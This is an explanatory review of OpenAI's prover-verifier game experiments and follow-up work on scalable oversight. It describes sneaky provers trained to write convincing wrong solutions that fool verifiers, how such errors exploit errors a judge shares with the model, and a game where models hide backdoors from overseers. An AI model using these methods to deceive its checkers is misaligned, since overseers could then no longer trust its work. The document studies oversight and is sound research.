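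In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues found that the pairwise loss and the usual cross-entropy loss led to similar dynamics overall, and they chose the pairwise loss for engineering convenience. The balancing probably matters more. Neither the pairwise loss nor the balancing helps when the verifier can't distinguish the solutions at all, because a constant score is then still the best it can do. The initial prover's ordinary mistakes help because they leave some pairs in the data that even a weak verifier can learn to rank.

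Balancing right and wrong solutions also doesn't stop the verifier from recognising which prover wrote each one. Suppose the helpful prover is right 95% of the time, the sneaky prover is right 5% of the time, and each writes half the solutions. The set is balanced, but a verifier that can only tell the two provers apart still ranks about 90% of right-wrong pairs correctly. It ties on nearly all the rest and misranks one pair in 400.

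### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards. Two of them depend on role alignment (right for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one).

The *signed relative convincingness* (SRC) reward starts by comparing solutions with each other. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and $V'$ is a solution's score minus the batch average. The reward is

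$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is role-aligned,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it is not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The *correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC) reward is the verifier's score $V$ for a role-aligned solution and −2 for any other. Under the third reward, called *goodharting*, the prover has no role and receives $V$ for any solution. The name comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

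Suppose the prover writes four solutions with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so their relative scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Solution | Score | SRC, helpful | CGC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, sneaky | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, very convincing | 2 | −1.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, fairly convincing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
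| Wrong, very unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, SRC gives its lowest reward to convincing wrong solutions, while CGC gives all wrong solutions the same reward. SRC departs from the theory by giving unconvincing solutions −1 whether they are right or wrong. The theorem's alignment condition fails because a wrong solution that scored 0.2 above the average would earn the helpful prover −0.2, more than the −1 for a right solution below the average. The convincingness condition also fails because all role-aligned solutions below the average earn the same reward.

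CGC meets both conditions as long as every score is above −2, which was true in practice. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the conditions in SRC to prioritize convincingness over role alignment, and report that this helped training converge.

### Later rounds took the sneaky prover longer

With the SRC reward and a verifier of relative size 1/1000, solutions in both roles became steadily more convincing within each round. The helpful prover's accuracy also rose for most of the round, then dropped towards the end. By the end of each of the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored, on average, at least as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Kirchner and colleagues stopped a round once the verifier had been fooled this thoroughly.

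In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more steps to reach that point. Under SRC, it gets a higher reward for a fairly convincing right solution than for a clumsy wrong one (−0.5 against −1 in the table), so training does little to push it toward wrong answers until it finds some that the verifier scores well. The number of steps before its accuracy fell below 10% rose from round to round, which suggests that such answers were getting harder to find.

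The two roles share weights and may interfere with each other, which could also explain that trend. But separately trained sneaky provers also took longer to fool later verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment without the mathematical fine-tuning, which had included some of the training problems, so the dynamics don't seem to depend on it.

OpenAI describes training as ending when the sneaky prover can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier. In practice, this means the prover found none in the steps it had. Because the prover starts afresh each round, running it again doesn't test the same thing as running it for longer, and a verifier that isn't fooled within 4,000 steps may still be fooled by 8,000.

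### The balanced best-of-n test

If an exploit takes more steps to find, the verifier might only have become harder to optimise against. To measure the scores more directly, Kirchner and colleagues used a *best-of-n* test, in which the verifier scores $n$ solutions to a problem and the test records whether the highest-scoring one is correct. They gave each set $n/2$ correct and $n/2$ incorrect solutions, all written by the helpful prover. An uninformative verifier would therefore pick a correct solution half the time at any $n$, however accurate the prover was.

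Large sets of solutions are useful because they expose rare mistakes. A verifier might rank 99% of wrong solutions below every right one but give the remaining 1% the highest scores of all. With one right and one wrong solution, it picks the right one 99% of the time. With 100 of each, it picks a right one only if none of the 100 wrong solutions is an exception, which has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A prover trained to be convincing will find such exceptions in the same way, by trying many solutions and keeping those that score best.

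For each test problem, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions from each round's helpful prover and had the verifier from the same round score them. The success rate was higher in later rounds. The solutions also changed between rounds, so the improvement can't be credited to the verifier alone. If the helpful prover learned to write more clearly, its mistakes may have become easier to spot, even for an unchanged verifier. This hardly matters for checkability, which concerns the pair of models, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the later verifier on solutions from elsewhere.

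The test's wrong solutions are the helpful prover's genuine mistakes, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the verifier can reject solutions designed to deceive. The test also can't distinguish a verifier that follows the steps from one that works out the answer itself and compares it with the last line. With a thousandth of the prover's compute, the verifier may well have been too weak to work out the answers, but a test with scrambled or missing steps would have shown how much the scores depend on the proof.

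### From many errors to one

The kinds of solutions that fooled the verifier changed over the rounds. In one example from the end of round 0, John takes three exams in a total of three hours. The first takes 45 minutes, the second takes twice as long, and the question asks how long the third takes. The correct answer is 180 − 135 = 45 minutes. The sneaky solution correctly doubles 45 to get 90, but every later step is wrong. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

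A convincing wrong solution from late in round 3 has one error. In the problem, Tom and Jerry want to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the areas of the rooms correctly, but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps are valid and give a total of $200, or $100 each, when the right answer is $75 each. A reader who knows that paint comes in whole gallons will approve of the rounding, which draws attention away from the division error just before it.

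To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest rating within a solution stayed very low in all rounds, while the average rating rose. This pattern is consistent with a shift from many errors to a few local ones. For example, if a solution has ten portions, each scored 1 if valid and 0 if flawed, five flaws give an average of 0.5 and one flaw gives 0.9, but the minimum is 0 either way. The low minimum also shows that GPT-4 could still find a flaw, so the errors were subtle for the small verifier but not for a large model checking the solutions piece by piece.

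The shift had exceptions. Another highly scored solution, also from late in round 3, answers a problem about a man who burns five logs a day from November to February and gets 75 logs from each tree. The right answer is 8 trees. The sneaky solution gives November 11 days, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, and concludes that he needs 17. After three rounds of training on wrong solutions, the verifier could still give a high score to a solution with several basic arithmetic errors.

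### Why the reward that fits the theorem did worse

With the CGC reward, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover in each round until its sneaky solutions were almost always wrong and as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. The number of training steps this took fell from round 1 to round 3 and started to rise only from round 5, so the verifier did not become steadily more robust. Within a round, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly than under SRC.

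The table of rewards suggests why. Under CGC, the sneaky prover earns −2 for any right solution and −1 for the very unconvincing wrong one, so the easiest way for it to improve is to give any wrong answer. Under SRC, that same wrong solution earns less than a fairly convincing right one, so the prover does better to keep writing like the helpful prover until it finds a convincing error. CGC therefore makes the two provers diverge early, before the sneaky solutions are convincing.

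Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this early split spoils the verifier's training, because the verifier can then learn to recognize the two styles instead of learning to check solutions. To measure separability, they trained a very small model, a *discriminator*, to tell which role had written a solution, and repeated this for every 400 steps of prover training. They reported the discriminator's *ROC AUC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen helpful solution a higher "helpful" score than a randomly chosen sneaky one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

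Under CGC, the discriminator could tell the roles apart almost perfectly throughout training. Under SRC, its ROC AUC came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. By then, the discriminator, which could read only surface features, could barely tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones, so judging by style would not have helped the verifier.

The measurements fit the explanation, but Kirchner and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and the causation could also run the other way. Once a verifier checks solutions well, a sneaky prover can only succeed by closely imitating good solutions, so low separability may result from robustness. The first SRC round also ended with nearly perfect separation, and training recovered from it. To test the hypothesis, a third model could rewrite all solutions in one style before the verifier trains on them. If high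 separability is what limits CGC, training on the rewritten solutions should produce a more robust verifier.

Tuning may also explain part of the gap. Kirchner and colleagues chose the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's data to suit SRC, then reused it for CGC. They say CGC might have done better with its own settings or more rounds. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to expect too much from the theorem, which doesn't cover what the verifier learns while the sneaky prover is still bad at fooling it.

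### Rewarding convincingness alone

The goodharting scheme drops the two roles and trains the prover to maximise the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues continue each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions are correct. They then add equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from throughout the round to the verifier's training data. This resembles the usual way of training a language model against a learned reward, except that they deliberately continue until the model exploits the reward's flaws.

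In theory, this reward lets the game settle with a prover that writes only right solutions and a verifier that scores wrong solutions almost as highly as right ones. In early rounds, though, the prover found wrong solutions that the verifier scored higher than right ones, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. Each collapse gave the next verifier new errors to learn from. These errors stop coming once a verifier is good enough to prevent a collapse within the available training steps, even if it still gives many wrong solutions high scores.

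In later rounds, the collapse generally took longer to occur. At a relative size of 1/1000, however, verifiers lost part of the improvement along the way and gained less from the scheme than medium-sized ones did. When Kirchner and colleagues attacked the resulting verifiers with sneaky provers trained on the SRC or CGC reward, robustness increased in some rounds but not in others. A pilot study also found no significant improvement in how well human judges could assess the solutions. Tuning is a less likely explanation for the weak result at 1/1000 than for the one with CGC, because here the team did choose the data proportions separately.

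Goodharting has an advantage in principle because it uses a single prompt and assigns no roles, so the verifier can't learn to recognise the role. But it didn't lead to a better verifier at this size, which suggests that removing this cue is not enough and that the verifier also needs errors written specifically to pass as correct solutions.

### How far the results reach

All of these results come from one easy dataset of grade-school word problems. The solutions follow a standard pattern of a few short calculations in order, which limits the ways a wrong solution can look right. A verifier that learned to recheck each calculation would catch many wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues would like to extend the method to harder mathematics, programming and less clear-cut material such as human preferences. Training requires an answer key, which is harder to get for less clear-cut subjects.

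Kirchner and colleagues also call their attacks far from complete, and say there is no simple way to check whether a verifier resists every sneaky prover of the same family. All their attackers learned from the verifier's scores. A fuller evaluation would add established attacks from research on adversarial robustness, including some that use the verifier's weights to search for inputs that fool it.

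The team's choice of settings also affects the main result. At relative size 1/1000, they adjusted the mix of old and new solutions according to whether robustness increased over the rounds, and then reported that it did. This shows that the method can work with a suitable mix, which was the aim, but it overstates how often the method would work without this tuning. For other settings, such as the learning rate, they used ChatGPT's defaults. They also varied the stopping rules between experiments, though they saw no qualitative difference between rounds that stopped early and those that didn't.

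### Adversarially trained verifiers since 2024

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* comes closest to repeating them. It used a similar reward and much smaller models, and the sneaky role again needed more training steps in the second round than in the first. In most other follow-up work, the verifier judges a single step instead of a whole solution. This gives it more precise feedback, because it learns which step is wrong rather than only that the final answer is wrong.

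In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against each other, one as a "sneaky generator" that turns a correct solution step into a faulty one, and the other as a critic that judges the step and explains its verdict. To check that a changed step was faulty, the researchers had a language model finish the solution several times from each version. They kept a pair only if the model reached the right answer in at least 75% of attempts from the original step and never from the altered one. The winner of each contest got a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the errors.

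The critic learned less from one-sided games. The first sneaky generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap remained after one round of training. Chen and colleagues therefore produced the second round of data by having the improved generator play against the older critic, and the critic trained on these closer games improved further. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, the much larger prover won easily at first.

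*Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) criticises the errors produced by the OpenAI method as superficial and repetitive, with altered constants or conclusions. The false division in the paint problem fits that description, but the answer of 75 for Shawna's father came from misreading the question. The paper's own system trains one 4-billion-parameter model both to hide errors and to diagnose them, and the paper reports diagnostic accuracy 16.8% to 31.4% higher than that of baselines such as GPT-4o. But the model sees the correct answer while it is trained to diagnose errors, so it can tell that a solution is wrong by comparing two numbers, and it learns to explain where the error is. That skill is useful for tutoring, but it isn't evidence that a verifier can reject wrong answers without knowing the right one.

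*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) is the largest test so far of whether such training helps in practice. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and other models can use it to choose between possible next steps. The researchers trained one based on Llama-3.1-8B against a generator that corrupts steps in reference solutions. Half of its training data was correct reference steps, and half was faulty steps from current and past generators. They included steps from past generators to prevent forgetting, much as in the OpenAI work.

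Juneja and colleagues then used the verifier to guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. They report that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best comparable verifier trained without an adversary, but a plain average of the 20 individual comparisons they print gives a gain of 2.3 points. The benefit also depended on two techniques that stabilise training: a bonus for keeping the models' outputs varied, and an update rule that takes the previous gradient into account to keep the players from cycling. On three of the benchmarks, with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, average accuracy was 84.7% with both techniques. Without them it was 77.9%, lower than the 81.3% reached with the verifier trained without an adversary.

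In both step-level systems, the correct training steps come largely from a different source than the faulty ones, which the generator writes. The verifier could therefore learn to recognise the generator's style, a problem Kirchner and colleagues suspected with CGC. The later evaluations are somewhat reassuring, because the mistakes in ProcessBench and in the benchmark solutions come from models that were not trained to deceive, and recognising the generator's style would not help a verifier there. However, these evaluations don't measure how well the finished verifier would perform against a new sneaky prover.

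As training went on, Juneja and colleagues' generator moved from miscounting the odd faces of a die to taking a simple average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one. The verifier still missed one kind of error, in which a solution applies a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted a solution that used the alternating series test on a series whose terms did not alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator was too small to produce such errors, so the verifier had little chance to learn to catch them.

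## How relative size and shared weights change the outcome

Most of the results so far come from a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Kirchner and colleagues also kept the prover fixed and varied the verifier's size, from a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute to an equal amount. Training worked in the middle of this range and failed at both ends.

### From a ten-thousandth to equal size

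The table covers the SRC reward, which puts convincingness ahead of role alignment, and the goodharting scheme, which rewards convincingness alone.

| Verifier's relative size | Training with SRC | Prover's solutions under SRC | Verifier's gain from goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable | Often wrong, close to gibberish | Smaller |
| 1/1000 to about 1/63 | Much the same across the range, with later verifiers harder to fool | Increasingly accurate | Smaller at 1/1000, largest from about 1/330 to 1/100 |
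| 1 | Verifier no harder to fool in later rounds | Accurate but hard to read | Smaller |

In the first round with the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to introduce "useful concepts" and "useful notations". It then treats the ages as dollars, calculates 3 × 5 as 190, adds 300 to get 385, and concludes that someone paid 385 dollars. Training against this verifier evidently rewarded phrases that have nothing to do with the father's age.

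When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions usually reached the right answer but were hard to follow. It is uncertain how hard they were to follow, because the only human judgements at this size come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed.

Under goodharting, larger verifiers, up to a relative size of 1/100, needed fewer rounds to keep the prover's accuracy from collapsing for 8,000 steps. Larger verifiers also led to provers with higher peak accuracy.

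### Attacks by separate sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers of several sizes, from five rounds of training, against attackers that had no helpful role and used the SRC, CGC and goodharting rewards. An SRC or CGC attack succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and these scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. A goodharting attack succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

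At a relative size of 1/100, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier from after round 0. At 1/1000, the SRC and goodharting attacks kept working until round 4.

The difference is large, but the step counts measure it only roughly. In the SRC and CGC attacks, the attacker has to match the verifier's scores for right solutions, so it needs a higher score against a verifier that scores those solutions higher. Attackers at different sizes therefore face slightly different tasks. The test also stops at 8,000 steps. The 1/100 verifier from round 1 withstood all of them, so the test can't show whether the verifiers from later rounds are even better.

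### Harder to fool without improving

Larger verifiers can be harder to fool even though a verifier the same size as the prover doesn't improve with training, because the first finding compares verifiers of different sizes and the second compares a verifier with earlier ones of its own size. Suppose attackers need 500 steps to fool a small verifier in round 0 and 4,000 in round 4, but 5,000 to fool a large verifier in both rounds. The large verifier is harder to fool throughout, but training has improved only the small one.

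These numbers are invented, and the equal-sized verifier may not have been so hard to fool. Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the advantage of size by comparing 1/1000 with 1/100. For the equal-sized verifier, they report the accuracy of the two roles during ordinary training, but they don't say whether the sneaky-only attacks covered it. Extending the trend from 1/100 to equal size would be a mistake.

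A verifier may also gain little because the previous one was hard to exploit and left it few errors to learn from. This may be why goodharting helped the equal-sized verifier less than medium-sized ones. It explains the SRC result less well, since Kirchner and colleagues say that both very small and very large verifiers perform poorly.

### Why training fails at the extremes

Kirchner and colleagues say they can't rule out poor settings as the cause of both failures. They tuned the data mix for SRC at a relative size of 1/1000 and reused it at all other sizes, and ChatGPT's default learning rate may not suit a much smaller or larger model.

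The mix doesn't seem to matter much near the verifier size at which the team tuned it, because training also worked with a verifier 1/63 the size of the prover. The goodharting runs support this, since medium-sized verifiers gained more even though the team tuned that mix at 1/1000 as well. But a verifier at 1/63 is only 16 times as large as the one the team tuned for, while an equal-sized verifier is 1,000 times as large, so success at 1/63 is weak evidence that the same mix suits an equal-sized verifier.

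The smallest verifier may be too weak to check solutions. In theory, a verifier that can't tell right from wrong does best by giving every solution the same score, which gives the prover no reason to write clearly. A real network's scores still vary a little with the wording, and reinforcement learning amplifies whatever raises them, which would explain the repeated promises of useful notation. But the smallest verifier did learn something. Under goodharting, the prover generally took longer to exploit later verifiers at all sizes, including 1/10,000.

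The SRC reward may have worsened the collapse, because it can give a wrong solution that scores just above average a higher reward than a right one that scores below it. If the scores have little to do with correctness, this can push even the helpful prover away from right answers and towards phrases the verifier scores highly. Repeating the run with CGC, which does not do this, would show how much of the collapse comes from SRC.

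Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of the equal-sized verifier because the two models closely resemble each other. False steps that look right to the prover would then tend to look right to the verifier too, so the prover would need less trial and error to find them. Similarity and size changed together in this experiment, since all the models came from the GPT-4 family and the equal-sized verifier was probably the one most like the prover. Testing an equal-sized verifier from another family would show which of the two matters.

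A verifier as large as the prover can probably solve many of the problems itself. The theorem for the helpful-and-sneaky game allows such a verifier to ignore the proof and compare final answers. If it did, a right answer would earn a high score however confusing the working was, which would explain why the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. The graph experiments of Hammond and Adam-Day fit this explanation, since a prover helped most when the verifier could check a solution but not find one.

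Scoring only the final line of each solution would test this explanation. Even if the verifier did ignore the proof, that would not explain why it gained no robustness. A verifier that solves the problem itself should reject most wrong answers, unless it tends to make the same mistakes as the prover.

### Sharing between roles, rounds and players

Whether two models make the same mistakes depends partly on what they share, and "shared weights" can mean several things in this game.

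The helpful and sneaky provers are a single model with two prompts. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this may cause the drop in the helpful prover's accuracy late in each round, since the same weights are also being trained to write convincing errors. In the sneaky-only attacks, which remove this sharing, later verifiers still took longer to fool, but they had been trained on the shared prover's solutions. Testing whether sharing causes the drop would require training separate helpful and sneaky provers from the start.

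In this setup, neither player keeps its weights from one round to the next, so an equal-sized verifier can't inherit flaws from earlier rounds through its weights. Whatever prevents it from improving must arise again in each round, either from the data or from what a model of that size learns from the data.

Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover and verifier as separate models from the same family. They did not test one set of weights in both roles, so their equal-size result is not direct evidence about a model that checks its own work.

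Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied self-checking without training models for it. They had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions on nine benchmarks, including the grade-school maths set that OpenAI used. Each judge reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Among the 21 models with post-training, better solvers accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions produced by themselves or by others in their family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

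Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's value by its *gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged solutions from another model family.

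A model may gain little from a separate self-check because it has already fixed the mistakes that the check would have caught. Solutions from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models contained phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of cases, respectively. A small gain therefore doesn't prove that a model can't detect its own errors.

### When judge and prover make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how similar two models are by how much they agree beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ for the agreement expected by chance, the measure is

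$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Take two models that each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, they would choose the same option about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, the similarity is about 0.42. (The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

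Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The questions came from a set of 8,707 that also had multiple-choice versions, which were used to measure the models' true accuracy and their similarity to the judges. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

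Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't establish cause. Establishing it would require a way to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models. On a separate leaderboard of 349 models, those that shared an architecture also agreed more.

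They then used a judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. This is the same shortcut as solving a problem yourself and comparing only the final answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company or family, because a judge marked a wrong answer correct when it had made the same error.

Solving the problem instead of checking the proof could also leave a trained verifier open to attack. Suppose the prover gives wrong answers to 100 problems, and the verifier would get half of them wrong itself. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the verifier accepts 30 of the 100. If they matched only at the chance rate of one in three, it would accept about 17. More rounds of training might not help, because the verifier trains on different problems from the prover, and the answer to one word problem doesn't supply the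 answer to another. This would link the two explanations for the equal-sized verifier's failure, that it solves problems instead of checking proofs and that the prover exploits the mistakes they share.

The 60% figure doesn't transfer directly to grade-school maths, where an answer can be any number and two models are therefore less likely to give the same wrong answer by chance. On the other hand, Kim and colleagues measured ordinary errors, whereas a sneaky prover gains by searching for errors that its verifier shares.

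All these judges are prompted models that haven't been trained on wrong solutions labelled as wrong. That training is how the verifier in a prover-verifier game is meant to overcome its blind spots, so the correlations are better evidence about a verifier's weaknesses before training than after it.

Goel and colleagues report one experiment in which small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, labelled data for training larger ones, with 7 to 9 billion. The larger models improved less on tasks where their errors were more like those of the small models. This suggests that a model learns more from a teacher that makes different mistakes. But the result applies only loosely to OpenAI's verifier, which learns from an answer key, because a correct key contains neither model's mistakes.

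A verifier from another developer may be less vulnerable to shared errors, but this protection could weaken as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) likewise found stronger error dependence among accurate frontier judges than in its main group of ten, including between judges from different providers.

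Adding more verifiers has limited value for the same reason. In the main group, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such judges would carry less information than five independent ones, by the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements. These figures cover only the errors that judges share with each other, not how often a judge shares an error with the model it is judging.

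### Oversight and the capability gap

Pretraining compute is only a rough guide to how well a verifier can check a prover. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compare capability directly, using Elo ratings. Under this system, borrowed from chess, a player rated 400 points above its opponent in a given game has ten-to-one odds of winning. They take each model's general capability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and fit separate ratings for its performance as overseer and as adversary in four games.

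Engels and colleagues predict that an overseer's performance stays flat until it is capable enough to play the game, then rises, and levels off once it has mastered the game. They confirmed the full three-part curve only on a simple counting game. The lower plateau loosely resembles the failure of OpenAI's smallest verifier.

Debate is the closest of the four games to prover-verifier training. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge chooses between them. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were not harder to judge. Engels and colleagues estimate a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the adversary is 400 points above the overseer in general capability. That is the highest figure for any of the games, but a judge who guessed would succeed 50% of the time.

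In another game, a model hid a backdoor in a program and the overseer had to find it. The overseer's estimated chance of success at the same gap was 10.0%. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models generate and judge solutions on 12 benchmarks. As the generators became more capable, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong solutions and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. A capable model's ordinary mistakes may be subtle because the obvious ones are gone, but a more capable model may not be any better at hiding a backdoor it plants on purpose.

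The value of a stronger verifier also depended on how hard the problem was. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers got steadily better at verification as their ability to solve such problems increased. On easy problems, extra ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only beyond a threshold.

These findings apply only indirectly to trained verifiers. Engels and colleagues assigned the adversarial roles by prompt, and Zhou and colleagues' generators weren't trying to deceive. A debate judge also sees arguments from both sides, while OpenAI's verifier scores one solution at a time. Elo points also don't convert to a ratio of compute, so a 400-point gap can't be placed on OpenAI's scale.

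The same ratio of verifier to prover compute may not suit every task. A verifier can have a thousandth of the prover's compute because it is small or because the prover is very large, and the errors it has to catch may differ greatly between the two cases. Kirchner and colleagues varied only the verifier and used problems that were easy for the prover. The range that worked for them, from 1/1000 to 1/63, could shift or narrow with a stronger prover or harder problems.

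## Tests with human judges

The verifiers in these experiments are small models, but the readers who matter most are people. Kirchner and colleagues therefore tested whether people can also check the proofs that a small model can check. Their main study did not test whether sneaky proofs that fool the model also fool people. Their evidence on that question comes from an earlier pilot, which they call potentially flawed.

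### Verdicts in 45 seconds

In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions to grade-school maths problems, spending at most 45 seconds on each. The solutions came from three sources: the prover before any reinforcement learning, the helpful prover at the end of each round of the game, and a prover trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. From each prover, the team took up to one right and one wrong solution per problem. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, worked for no more than four hours and got no feedback on their verdicts. The team collected 15,983 judgements, a little over 200 per person.

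Because right and wrong solutions were balanced, Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% means a J of 0.6.

Kirchner and colleagues left out four contractors whose results they couldn't distinguish from chance. This raises the average accuracy only slightly. If the other 71 were right 80% of the time and these four 50%, including them would lower the average to 78.4%. The exclusion should affect comparisons between provers even less, since every contractor judged solutions from all of them.

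### Right answers that people struggled to check

The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the starting prover. They became slower and less accurate with the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. If the error rate had started at 20%, doubling it would reduce J from 0.6 to 0.2.

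As this training went on, the prover's solutions grew longer and worked out each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it encouraged neither readable solutions nor misleading ones. People's accuracy fell most on problems that the prover could not solve reliably, which is where a reader most needs to notice mistakes.

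Over the rounds of the game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting prover's, and the helpful prover solved many more problems. According to OpenAI, it achieved half of the improvement that comes from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for a prover trained only for correctness, which implies about 40% for the starting prover.

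OpenAI describes the game as making text easier for people to evaluate. This is true compared with correctness-only training and earlier rounds of the game, but people could already check the starting prover's solutions equally well.

It is also unclear how much of the final legibility is due to the verifier. A prover trained only for correctness passes through 60% accuracy on its way to 80%, and its solutions at that point might be readable too. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped this training at a less accurate but more legible stage, though they know of no principled rule for when to stop. A comparison at equal accuracy would settle the matter. Until someone makes one, the improvement across rounds is the better evidence for the game, because only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. (The rounds also differed in length, so this evidence isn't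 conclusive.)

### Effects of the time limit and the choice of problems

With enough time, most adults could solve a grade-school problem themselves and compare answers without reading the proof. The time limit makes this harder. Under the instructions, contractors also could not use scratch paper or calculators, and did not need to solve the problem.

But a time limit penalises long solutions as well as obscure ones. Someone who reads four words a second can read only 180 words in 45 seconds, and contractors who ran out of time had to guess. Some of the errors on the correctness-only solutions may therefore reflect their length. Giving a second group several minutes per solution would show how many. The study measures how well people check easy maths under time pressure, which may not predict how well they would check a problem they could never solve.

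Kirchner and colleagues also excluded every problem for which they had only right or only wrong solutions. In each round, about a third of the problems had 128 attempts that were all right or all wrong. The exclusion kept contractors from scoring well by guessing which problems were hard for the prover. However, it removed the problems that the prover always got wrong, and legibility had suffered most where the prover was unreliable. It also removed the problems that the prover always got right, where legibility probably suffered least, so the exclusion could have raised or lowered the measured loss of legibility.

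### Sneaky solutions in the pilot

The wrong solutions in the main study were mistakes by provers trained to give correct solutions. Only the pilot tested people on the sneaky prover's solutions. Ten contractors had one minute per solution, and over a month they judged the solutions in order of round, starting with round 0. They caught a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell from round to round.

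Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected these results. Fatigue alone could produce the decline, while learning would make a real decline look smaller. Because the contractors saw the rounds in order, the effects of changes in the prover can't be separated from the effects of changes in the contractors.

The measure has another problem, which is that nearly all of a sneaky prover's solutions are wrong late in a round, so accuracy on them mostly reflects how often people say "false". It would also fall if people became more willing to approve everything. Ruling this out would require their verdicts on correct solutions from the same sessions. The paper's abstract reports the decline alongside the main study's result without this caveat.

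The human results for goodharting and for the equal-sized verifier also come from the pilot. With ten people, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate gain from goodharting, and fatigue could have cancelled one out. Kirchner and colleagues ran no human tests of the CGC reward, because training with it had gone worse.

### People fooled by models trained for approval

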